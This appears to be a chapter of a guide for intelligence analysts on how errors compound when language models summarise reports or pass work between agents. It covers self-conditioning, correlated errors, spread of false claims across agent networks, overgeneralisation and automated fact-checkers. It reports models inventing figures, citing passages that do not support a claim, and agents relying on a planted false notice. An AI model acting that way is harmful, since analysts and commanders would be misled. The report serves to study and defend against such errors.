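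All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this experiment, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 1% error rate, that would have taken about 69 turns. The models' accuracy on individual steps also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues measured this by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so earlier mistakes did not count against it.

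One possible explanation is that the conversation was getting longer, and models often do worse with long inputs. Another is that the models were reading their own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and larger models were no more resistant than small ones to this effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The effect makes some sense because the models are trained to predict likely text, and a page of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

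By contrast, Qwen3 reasoning models with "thinking" switched on, which write out intermediate working before they answer, were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. These models learn partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards getting the task right rather than continuing the text, and the software removes their earlier working before each new turn. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) offer some support for the first reason in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They found that models trained on examples with artificial mistakes and corrections often repeated their original mistake even after catching it. They think this helps explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own errors, works better.

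Reasoning models can still compound errors. The Qwen3 models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their working. Presumably they added up the numbers again each time, which was possible because they still had the dictionary and all the words. An AI that receives only another agent's summary of the *Corvina* report cannot redo the work in this way, so it may reason correctly from "missile parts" to a false conclusion about the crane. This is a good reason to send the original reports with every summary.

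In models without thinking, removing the earlier conversation reduced self-conditioning, but asking the model to verify its own answers did not fully eliminate it.

The evidence on newer models is thinner. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solve spatial reasoning problems with and without earlier errors in the conversation, using 50 attempts at each problem. A correlation close to 1 between the two sets of solve rates would mean that a model tends to succeed on the same problems in both cases. When the conversation included two of the model's own wrong answers, the correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two newer models seem steadier, but their earlier mistakes still altered which problems they got right. The correlation doesn't show how far accuracy fell, since a model could get worse at every problem equally and still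 score 1.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also tests the Qwen3 family, using a task in which the model writes down a counter and reads it back at every step. Inserting blocks of text harmed the counter far more than the work within each step. The same problem could affect any long-running job in which a model keeps its own tally of incidents or sightings.

Very small models may be worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tests models with fewer than two billion parameters on requests to software tools and finds that they are much more likely to choose a request after seeing it fail. In one case, the probability rose from 9% to 86%.

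Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the running-total experiment on the strongest models of late 2026. These models are probably much better at the task itself. Even in 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, or about one error in 10,000 steps. It is harder to say whether the newer models have also stopped self-conditioning in long jobs with tools and documents. Sinha and colleagues found the effect in more realistic tests of AI agents, such as web shopping.

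### Being right once and being right every time

Most published accuracy figures come from asking each question once. An agency that runs the same tool on thousands of reports needs to know whether the tool would answer correctly every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model consistently answered all its variants correctly across repeated runs. Each of the five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they failed because they were inconsistent, not because they lacked the ability.

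The questions were based on ones that at least one recent model had got wrong, so these rates shouldn't be applied directly to summaries. The gap between the two scores is more informative than either score. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

*EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about land changes seen in four decades of satellite imagery, a task closer to intelligence work. Each model answered 226 questions three times.

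| Model | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Wrong all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 184 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 83 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 89% of its individual answers. It was right in all three runs on 85% of the questions, compared with about 70% if its errors had been independent from one run to the next, because its errors tended to recur on the same questions.

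This limits what an analyst can learn by running a tool again. For Claude Opus 5.5, a second or third run could expose the 13 questions it got right on some runs and wrong on others, but not the 20 where it repeated the same wrong answer. Rerunning helps more with the cheaper models, which are inconsistent much more often, although there are also more questions they always get wrong.

Asking a different model only helps if it fails on different questions. Three models that are each wrong 10% of the time will all be wrong on one question in a thousand if their errors are independent, and on one in ten if their errors always coincide. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people on published experiments about human judgement, and finds that the experiments on which Claude Opus 4.7 does badly are mostly hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro as well. Correlated errors probably make agreement between the models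 on GenAI.mil weaker evidence than it appears, though how much weaker depends on the task.

### How a false claim spreads among agents

A growing number of systems divide work among several AI agents. Each agent is a language model with a role, such as researcher or reviewer, and reads the other agents' messages. A claim can therefore return to an agent that has already passed it on, and none of the formulas above account for this.

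Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, borrow a model from the study of epidemics. It follows one false claim through a network of agents, and has three ingredients:

- β is the probability that an agent adopts the claim in a given round because one particular agent whose messages it reads already holds it. Adopting means asserting the claim or relying on it.
- δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, whether through a check, a correction or simple forgetting.
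- A is a table of ones and zeros, called a matrix, that records who reads whom. The entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j, and 0 otherwise.

Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t. The chance that agent j passes it to agent i in that round is β·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t). If these attempts are independent, the chance that none succeeds is the product of (1 − β·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t)) over all the other agents. Subtracting the product from 1 gives fᵢ(t), the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. An agent can hold the claim in the next round either because it already held it and did not drop it, or because it has newly adopted it:

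sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·fᵢ(t)

Early on, few agents hold the claim and all these probabilities are small. The factor (1 − sᵢ) is then close to 1, and fᵢ is close to β times the sum of sⱼ over the agents that agent i reads. For the network as a whole,

s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]·s(t)

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. How fast this grows depends on the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A). It is the size of A's largest eigenvalue, which for a network with loops is roughly the factor by which the links alone would multiply a signal each round in the long run. The claim therefore multiplies by about (1 − δ) + βρ(A) per round. It spreads if this is more than 1, which means if βρ(A) is greater than δ.

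If three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a reviewer) all read one another, each reads two others, so ρ(A) = 2. With β = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, βρ(A) is 0.4, which is more than δ, so the probability that each agent holds a claim grows by about a tenth each round, from 1% to 1.1% and then 1.2%. Growth slows as more agents hold the claim, because fewer are left to adopt it, and in the full equation the probability levels off at about 23%.

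If each agent reads only one other, in a circle, ρ(A) falls to 1, βρ(A) falls to 0.2, and the claim dies out by itself. It also dies out if the agents keep all their links but check more, so that δ rises to 0.5. Within the model, cutting links and improving checks are interchangeable to some extent, which is useful when one is easier than the other.

#### A chain breaks the rule

The *Corvina* report went from the desk officer to the person who merged the sources, then to the analyst and the briefer, and nobody sent anything back. In a one-way chain like this, ρ(A) is zero because a signal following the links stops at the last agent. The rule therefore never predicts that a claim will spread, however readily the agents accept claims.

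A false claim can reach the end of a chain even though a chain has no loops. If each of three people or agents passes it on with probability 0.92, an error in the desk officer's summary reaches the briefing 0.92³ = 78% of the time. The rule shows whether a claim will keep multiplying in a network with loops, but a claim that reaches a commander only once can still mislead them. For a chain, it is better to multiply the probabilities at each handover than to use ρ(A). To keep the error out of the briefing 90% of the time, each of the three would have to stop it a little more than half the time, assuming they miss errors independently.

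The value of 0.92 comes from an experiment by Xie and colleagues. They gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword, let the agents exchange messages for five rounds, and repeated this 20 times. They then fitted β and δ to the share of agents whose output contained the codeword. The values of ρ(A) in the table follow from the layout of each network.

| Network | Fitted β | Fitted δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Agents with the codeword at the end |
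|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hub linked both ways to four others | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

The equation matches the observed curves closely, but this is weak evidence for it because each fit adjusts two parameters to only four points. The fitted δ is also close to zero everywhere, as expected when agents have no reason to doubt a codeword, so almost any network with a loop satisfies the rule. In a fourth network, Xie and colleagues added some return links to the chain. This can only raise ρ(A), yet the codeword reached fewer agents (82%). With so few trials, the drop may be due to chance. They describe the rule as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk, which seems right.

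#### Real frameworks and a more believable error

Xie and colleagues also tested an error that an agent might act on, an outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six popular software frameworks they tested for running teams of agents, every agent came to rely on the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, 89% did. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the error from spreading. However, the notice was part of the first agent's standing instructions, which models learn to treat as authoritative. When they instead put a plainly worded false claim into an ordinary message, it almost never reached the final product, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did 47% of the time. Claims worded to seem credible got through far more often. An unintentional error by a fluent model probably falls somewhere in between.

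How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks organised around a central coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached 10% of agents in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. If an organisation can check only one agent, it should probably check the one that merges the other agents' work.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse with time. They counted 1.0 rounds of contaminated output before a correction at step 2, and 3.9 before a correction at step 6. But a later correction will nearly always come after more contaminated output, so the count measures how much needs cleaning up and does not show whether a late correction works.

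### Recording where claims came from and sending them back

To contain such errors, Xie and colleagues built a validation layer that combines provenance with rollback. It intercepts every message between agents, splits it into atomic claims, and compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It then gives each claim one of three labels, including green for claims that follow from the record and red for claims that contradict it. Green claims pass through. If a message contains red claims, the layer holds it and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite. After a set number of failed attempts, the layer drops the red claims and sends the rest.

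Yellow claims are neither confirmed nor contradicted, and what happens to them depends on the operating mode. In Speed mode, the layer forwards them tagged as uncertain. In Balanced mode, it looks for outside evidence only when the claim comes from an influential agent, such as one that summarises or makes decisions. In Strict mode, it investigates all of them. The record also includes the source and time of each claim, so an investigator can replay old logs to find where an error entered, which outsiders could not do in the case of the Chinese ship.

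The tests covered three of the six frameworks and used planted false claims in data analysis, mathematics and school science. Xie and colleagues compared the layer with self-review, in which each agent rereads its own message before sending it.

| Method | Final output free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable output | Seconds per usable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
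| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The mode that uses the fewest tokens provides most of the benefit. Strict adds another five percentage points but uses nearly three times as many tokens. These figures are averages, and results were worse for some types of planted claim. In LangGraph, Speed kept only 58% of outputs clean for one type, and no mode kept more than 77% clean for another.

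The table has a column for usable outputs because a system can avoid errors by producing nothing of value. AGrail, an existing tool that replaces suspect messages with a placeholder, kept 79% of outputs free of the false claim, but only 11% were both free of it and usable.

Xie and colleagues also tested the layer with parts removed. Without the power to block or return a message, it still detected errors and attached its labels, using 35,000 tokens per run, but only 3% of outputs were clean, compared with 2% with no layer. Warnings that nobody had to act on therefore made almost no difference in this experiment. When the layer judged whole messages instead of atomic claims, 40% of outputs were clean, but results varied greatly between runs.

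Such a layer would probably help less in intelligence work. The tests had known answers, and the layer could look up evidence in a knowledge base the researchers had built, but no knowledge base lists the contents of the *Corvina*'s crates. "Missile parts" would stay yellow even in Strict mode, and the layer would forward it with a tag. The tag may help, but only if the next agent or person takes notice of it.

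An error in the confirmed record would be worse. Later claims that follow from it would get a green label, and a true claim that contradicts it would be sent back for correction. Such an error could enter the record fairly easily. When the small model that does the first screening was tested on claims that people had labelled, one in five of those it marked green did not follow from the evidence. Someone therefore needs to be able to withdraw a confirmed claim and everything the layer approved because of it.

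*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related design that records every change in what an agent treats as established and rejects changes with too little evidence. The paper warns that a system can store an early error in memory as an assumption and later retrieve it as apparent corroboration. A record of sources would show that the corroboration is a repeat of the original claim.

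### When errors shrank instead

Passing work between agents can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) split each agent's answer into atomic claims and scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported), using reference facts and a language model as judge. They divided the last agent's average score by the first agent's to get an "amplification factor", which is above 1 if errors grew and below 1 if they shrank.

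The researchers ran 500 chains on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. In chains of two agents, the average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a factor of 0.84. In chains of three, it fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.64.

Some of this improvement may not come from working in a chain. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in these runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA's overall average, for example, matches the average for the last agent in the three-agent chains to six decimal places. The third answer might be better because it built on two others, or because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims.

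A further experiment that varied the order of the agents suggests both are true. GPT-5.3's score improved from about 0.42 when it went first to 0.33 or 0.34 when it went last, apparently because it saw the other answers. Chains that ended with LLaMA still did better, at 0.26 to 0.27. Jamshidi and colleagues think later rewriting made LLaMA's answer worse when it went first, but they don't give the first agent's score for those chains, so it is hard to be sure.

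Following individual claims from one agent to the next shows that the next agent corrected 35% of them, made another 19% less wrong, left 21% as they were, and made 7% worse. So some errors grew even while the average error fell, and they did so more often at the first handover (9%) than at the second (6%).

The agents also deleted 11% of claims and "overcorrected" 4%, meaning they distorted or removed something that had been right. Over the three-agent chains, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. A chain of agents can evidently lower its error score partly by dropping material. In an intelligence summary, the dropped material could include caveats, such as the fact that the dock worker had not seen inside the crates. The caveats that survive may also be weaker, since repeated rewriting can make a claim sound more certain.

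These results are compatible with Xie and colleagues' finding that an error reached nearly every agent, though they seem to contradict it. Jamshidi and colleagues average over all the claims in an answer, and that average can improve while one false claim remains uncorrected. The agents also differed in what they could check. A model can correct a wrong statement about photosynthesis because it has seen thousands of correct ones in training, but an agent could not have learned from training that a notice about a data source was out of date. Errors probably shrink when later agents have independent knowledge to check them against, and spread when those agents have only the earlier message.

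A report on the *Corvina* is mostly of the second kind. A model might well correct an error in a freighter's draught or a port's name, but it has no independent knowledge of what this ship loaded on 3 May. Adding agents to the chain will not supply that knowledge unless at least one of them goes back to the dock worker's report.

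## Checking a summary against its sources

To find faithfulness errors, a reviewer splits the summary into atomic claims, finds the passage that should support each one, and judges whether it does. To find omissions, the reviewer then works from the sources to the summary.

### A worked example

Suppose a model writes this summary of the three *Corvina* sources, where A is the dock worker's report, B the intercepted call and C the public register:

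> On 3 May the *Corvina* loaded 40 crates of missile parts at Port Ansel (A). It is bound for Tarsk (A), where a shipping agent has asked for a heavy crane to unload it (A, B). The ship changed owner in April (C).

These three sentences contain six claims.

| Claim | What the sources contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The *Corvina* loaded 40 crates at Port Ansel on 3 May | A: the same | Supported |
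| The crates contain missile parts | A: labels reading "pump parts", and the worker did not see inside | Not supported |
| The *Corvina* is bound for Tarsk | A: the worker heard this from a colleague | Supported only as hearsay |
| A shipping agent in Tarsk asked for a heavy crane | B: the same | Supported |
| The crane is for unloading the *Corvina* | A: no crane. B: no ship's name | Not supported |
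| The *Corvina* changed owner in April | C: the same | Supported |

Splitting a sentence into separate claims matters most for the first sentence. A reviewer who judges that sentence as a whole will find the right ship, date, port and number in the dock worker's report, and may miss the invented cargo. Each claim also has to make sense by itself. "To unload it" becomes "for unloading the *Corvina*" because the error is in what "it" refers to.

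The claim about missile parts is rated "not supported" rather than "contradicted" because the label could be false and nobody looked inside. A contradicted claim needs correcting, while an unsupported one has to be removed from the summary but might still be worth investigating.

The claim about the crane merges two sources. Both citations are genuine and both sources are accurate, but neither connects the crane to this ship. An analyst may well think the connection is likely and can record it as a judgement, but in the summary it looks like something a source reported.

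To find omissions, the reviewer lists the facts in each source and looks for them in the summary. It's best to make this list before reading the summary, because a fluent text can make whatever it leaves out seem unimportant. The dock worker's report yields three missing facts: the labels, the unseen contents and the second-hand destination. A summary has to leave things out, so the reviewer should restore a fact only if the reader might draw a different conclusion without it. All three pass that test here:

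> On 3 May a dock worker saw the *Corvina* load 40 crates labelled "pump parts" at Port Ansel, but did not see inside them (A). The worker heard from a colleague that the ship was going to Tarsk (A). A shipping agent there has asked for a heavy crane, without naming a ship (B). The *Corvina* changed owner in April (C).

The corrected version is longer, which is a drawback for a desk officer with two hundred reports to get through. It also still contains the dock worker's miscount.

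### Why a genuine citation may not support its claim

A working link shows only that a document exists. In many systems, the model writes citations the same way it writes the rest of the sentence, so a citation can appear wherever one would look natural. *Averaging Bias* (2026) describes an AI-written answer from a public test set that credited a company called Saffron Edge with cloud services. The passage it cited was about Miami-Dade's in-house cloud and did not mention the company.

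A reviewer would catch that error by opening the passage. Errors are harder to catch when the summary uses words from the passage but relates them incorrectly. *Averaging Bias* gives another example, in which a summary put Barcelona "six points clear" when the manager in the source was six games away from winning the title. A reviewer skimming the source for "Barcelona" and "six" would find both and could miss the mistake.

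A citation can also support only part of its sentence, as with the 40 crates of missile parts, or lead to a document that repeats another. The reviewer should therefore write down the exact words that support the claim. If no such words exist, the reviewer will usually notice while looking for them.

### How often summaries overgeneralise

The largest study of overgeneralisation, a common error in summaries, is Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarised. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped quantities ("patients benefit" instead of "75% of patients"), put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

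Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts contained one, first with a plain request and then with an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

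Asking for accuracy made most models worse and nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion. Someone who adds "be accurate" to a prompt and then checks less carefully is probably worse off. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, although people using an ordinary chat window usually can't change this setting.

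Peters and Chin-Yee also found that expert-written summaries of 100 medical articles did not generalise significantly more than the articles themselves. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

Not every statement counted in these rates is false, since moving a result into the present tense is often harmless and some broad conclusions are justified. In intelligence work, though, the scope of a claim is often what matters. "Two guards at the depot said in March that they had not been paid" supports much less than "guards at the depot are not being paid", and a reader could forecast a mutiny from the second version.

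In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters and Chin-Yee suggest two reasons why chatbots overgeneralise. Models may learn to do so from their training texts, whose human authors also overgeneralise, and the people who rate answers during later training may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. Nobody seems to have repeated the study on models from 2026.

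#### Measurements on 2026 models

Newer figures cover unsupported content in general. Vectara, a company that builds retrieval systems, asks models to summarise documents and scores the summaries with its own automated detector, counting any that score below 0.5 as hallucinations. CodingFleet, a blog that reproduces these results, lists a hallucination rate of 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 on more than 7,700 documents about law, medicine, finance and education.

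That is roughly one summary in eight, not one claim in eight, and the figure depends on a detector that makes mistakes. CodingFleet also points out that Claude Opus 4.7 does very well on a different test, of whether a model admits it doesn't know something. A model can evidently be good at admitting ignorance and still add unsupported details to a summary.

Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested whether models invent a figure when asked for one that a document doesn't contain. In results from August 2026, Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, didn't invent a figure on any of the 204 questions. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing one 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. So an analyst who asks for the total weight of the *Corvina*'s crates, which no source gives, could get an invented answer from some good models. Asking whether the report gives a weight, and for the exact words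 if it does, is probably safer.

### Errors in threat research

Intelligence work requires a model to select, combine and interpret several documents, not just shorten one. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) gave models three exercises used to train analysts, each with dozens of reports and a hidden plot. The models mostly produced superficial summaries. Current models are far stronger, but later studies of cyber threat intelligence, which covers who is attacking computer systems and how, found some of the same weaknesses.

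*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks from the daily work of Microsoft's threat analysts: choosing which public articles deserve attention, finding further information and drafting parts of a report. The models tested included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, both long superseded, so the pattern of errors is more useful than the scores.

GPT-4o accepted 99% of the articles that the analysts wanted, but 64% of the articles it accepted were ones they didn't want. It did fairly well at extracting technical traces of an attack, such as file hashes and internet addresses, and 82% of those it listed were right. It did badly at interpreting behaviour. When it matched attackers' actions to a standard catalogue of techniques, only 28% of its matches were right, and it found only 23% of the techniques that experts had identified. Its explanations of how an attack happened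 scored 3.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while its descriptions of who was behind the attack scored 1.5. A reviewer with little time should therefore probably start with the claims about who was behind an attack and why.

A quick check would have missed one of the extraction errors, in which a model mistook the identifier of a software change for the hash of a malicious file. The string was in the article, so someone who only searched for it would have found it.

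Microsoft's analysts use a system that checks such details against outside databases and incorporates corrections from experts. The system raised precision on technical traces (the share of listed items that were right) by 2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. It also raised precision on techniques, but all four models then found slightly fewer of the techniques they should have found, so a check that removes doubtful claims can evidently remove correct ones too.

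The paper's discussion of these results contains two errors that a reviewer could practice finding. It gives the gain on technical traces as 26 points, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point in GPT-4o's gain of 2.6. It also reports that o3-mini's precision on techniques rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Both numbers are in the detailed results, but 0.28 is GPT-4o's starting score, and o3-mini started at 0.35. As with the *Corvina*'s crane, two real figures were combined into a claim that neither supports.

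#### Sources that disagree

In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied why models fail at this work by testing general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and specialised security models on existing tests and real threat reports. Conflicting reports were the most common problem for the general-purpose models, occurring in about 25% of all cases. For example, according to some official advice on a 2021 attack on Microsoft's email servers, a patch fully solved the problem, but according to other advice, the attackers' hidden access could survive it. This conflict led one model to overrate the patch.

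Models also connected things just because a document mentioned them together. Microsoft's monthly security bulletins list many vulnerabilities. When a threat report cited one vulnerability from a bulletin, GPT-5 concluded that attackers had exploited all the others listed there in the same campaign. Early mistakes of this kind compound because, as Meng and colleagues found, later stages of the work treat them as "facts" and have little chance of disproving them.

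The remedies they tested are easy to copy. The system groups passages by source, attaches a date to each, and requires the model to write down who claims what before it reaches a conclusion. Failures over conflicting reports fell from 25% to 4% of cases, while failures on unfamiliar patterns in new threats fell less, from 22% to 8%. These figures are approximate because people checked fewer than 2% of cases by hand at each stage of classification.

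#### Drafting a report and verifying one

A system's ability to draft well does not show that its drafts are reliable. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies and treats reporting and verification as separate stages. Fourteen studies focused mainly on collecting information, but only six focused mainly on verifying it. None proposed a complete verification process that combined comparing sources, checking provenance and detecting deception.

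More than twenty of the studies named hallucination as a concern. Only one measured how often it occurred in the final output of an open-source intelligence system, and the rate was 4%. That system retrieved documents from a private, well-organised collection, and outsiders can't repeat the test. Palmieri and colleagues regard 4% as what a system can achieve under favourable conditions. An agency with messier sources should expect more errors, though nobody has measured how many more.

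### Automated checkers

Checking every claim by hand takes time, so developers have automated the job in several ways.

An entailment model takes a source passage and a claim and estimates whether the claim follows from the passage. Developers train it on pairs of texts labelled by people. It runs quickly and needs little computing power, but it may give only a yes or no. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) points out that FactCC, an early checker of this type, cannot distinguish a mild paraphrase from a complete fabrication. Many later checkers first split a text into atomic claims, as a human reviewer would, but then combine the verdicts into one score. *CHI* (2026) argues against this because a summary with three wrong names gets the same score as one with three wrong numbers. A reviewer therefore needs the list of failed claims as well as the score.

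An AI judge is a general-purpose language model told to make the same comparison and, usually, to explain its verdict. It handles long or awkward passages better but costs more, and it may give a plausible explanation for a wrong verdict.

Repeated sampling needs no source. The writing model generates several versions of an answer, and the system flags details that change between them, on the theory that invented details vary more than real ones. A variant runs an AI judge on the same question several times and converts its answers into a probability. Both methods can expose inconsistent mistakes but not ones that the model makes every time.

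#### Measured error rates

Results vary so much between tests that a single accuracy figure for "AI checkers" would be meaningless.

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life and had AI judges look for errors in the answers. The best judges reached an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors that are flagged. If the two shares were equal, a judge with this score would miss 7% of the errors, and 7% of its flags would be false alarms. But the test covered one person's biography and had a complete answer key, which makes it about as easy as such a test can be.

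At the other extreme, *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) tested a checker that uses word statistics and needs very little computation, on 2,246 news summaries in which people had marked the errors. The checker rated a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct passage 58.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.585), compared with 50% for guessing. It did somewhat better on names that were not in the article (AUC 0.646). It did not detect confused references, such as an "it" that points to the wrong thing, and it performed at chance on a separate set of summaries in which most errors were misleading paraphrases. It might have flagged an invented port in the *Corvina* summary, but it probably would not have flagged the crane.

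Vectara has tried to improve on its own detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes an AI judge that receives examples of hallucinations that people have marked before it gives a verdict. These examples substantially improved its results.

All these error rates are accurate only if the human labels are right. *Averaging Bias* questions those labels, because people's judgements of faithfulness are not reliable for individual sentences, even in well-known test sets. A checker can therefore be marked wrong for finding an error that the human labellers missed. An organisation could test a checker on its own reports by planting known errors in some summaries and counting how many the checker finds.

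#### Checkers for omissions

Language models are bad at noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original text and a copy with parts removed, and asked them what was missing. They performed poorly, especially when there were fewer omissions, but did much better when placeholders marked the gaps. This suggests numbering the facts in the source and asking the model about each one separately. For example, "Does the summary mention that the worker did not see inside the crates?" is easier to answer than "What is missing?"

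*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) automates a similar idea. The method changes one fact in the source, for example from 40 crates to 25, and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. The probability should drop sharply if the summary includes the number of crates and change little if it doesn't. The method is promising but not yet dependable. Its main unsolved problem is what Karkehabadi and colleagues call semantic invariance, presumably because rewording a source can also shift the probability when the meaning stays the same.

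Neither method identifies which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) addresses that problem in hospitals, where evaluations have found omissions to be the most common failure in AI-written summaries of patient records. The system learns from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. It predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would have included, and flags those that the AI's summary doesn't cover. Its predictions were better than an AI judge's, and checking a summary took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents.

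An intelligence service could train something similar on its archive if it has enough old summaries paired with their sources. But the system would learn analysts' past choices about what to include, even the bad ones. If analysts routinely left out how a source knew something, the system would not flag that omission.

### HemingwAI

HemingwAI is one of the few publicly described checkers built specifically for military use. Adams and Banerjee (2026) presented it in the paper *HemingwAI* at a Naval Postgraduate School symposium that spring. They and their co-authors work or have interned at ASRC Federal, the contractor that built it. The checker runs on isolated networks and can check the output of any language model.

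HemingwAI breaks a model's answer into short claims, each relating two things, then searches a collection of reference documents for evidence and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The user sees the claims highlighted in the answer and can click through to the page that supports or contradicts each one. An early version named only the document, but the company's military experts asked for page numbers because Army manuals run to hundreds of pages. In one demonstration, a model expanded the abbreviation PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI flagged the error and linked to the paragraph with the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements".

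The confidence score is the number of verified claims divided by the total. In one example, 18 of 22 claims passed, for a score of 81.8%. A small language model separately rates how complete, relevant and subjective the answer is.

That score is easy to understand but a poor measure of risk, because every claim counts equally. A 40-claim report on the *Corvina* in which only "missile parts" was wrong would score 97.5%, while a report with four misspelt names might score 90% and be much safer to act on. The list of failed claims is therefore more useful than the score. The method also assumes that the reference documents are correct. That is reasonable for Army doctrine, where the manual defines the term, but a summary that repeats the dock worker's miscount would get full marks.

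Adams and Banerjee tested HemingwAI on HaluBench, a public set of about 15,000 questions and answers, each with a reference passage and a label showing whether the answer contains a hallucination. In runs of 100 random questions, HemingwAI was 11% to 21% better at telling good answers from bad ones than Llama 3.2, a small 2024 model, acting as a judge without the system around it. The paper's text does not give the absolute accuracy of either, so a buyer can't work out how many hallucinations HemingwAI misses.

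The comparison may also have favoured HemingwAI. The developers loaded the reference passages into its search system, but for the baseline they mention only that Llama saw the question and the answer. If Llama did not see the passages, some of the improvement came from having the evidence, and a simple AI judge with the same passages might have done nearly as well.

The other test was a pilot in which ASRC Federal's own experts asked questions about Army doctrine. Adams and Banerjee report that the experts' judgements closely matched the system's and that the system can reduce the time analysts spend on review, but they give no figures for either claim. A convincing trial would use outside analysts and conflicting field reports, and would count the errors HemingwAI missed as well as those it caught.

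### When a checker shares the writer's mistakes

Correlated errors weaken an automated check, especially when the same model writes and checks the summary, but also when different models do. Meng and colleagues compared how people and models classified the failures in their study. People put 7.6% of cases in the category for reasoning that relied too much on memorised patterns, while GPT-5 put 14.4% there and Gemini 11.3%. A debate among four models still ended at 12.4%. The models erred in the same direction, so debate did not remove the error.

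Overgeneralisation is probably another shared weakness. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how people and models interpret broad statements such as "parental warmth is protective", and suggests that models may be less sceptical of them than people. A model that barely distinguishes "guards are not being paid" from "two guards were not paid in March" may write the first when the source supports only the second, and may also approve it when checking the summary.

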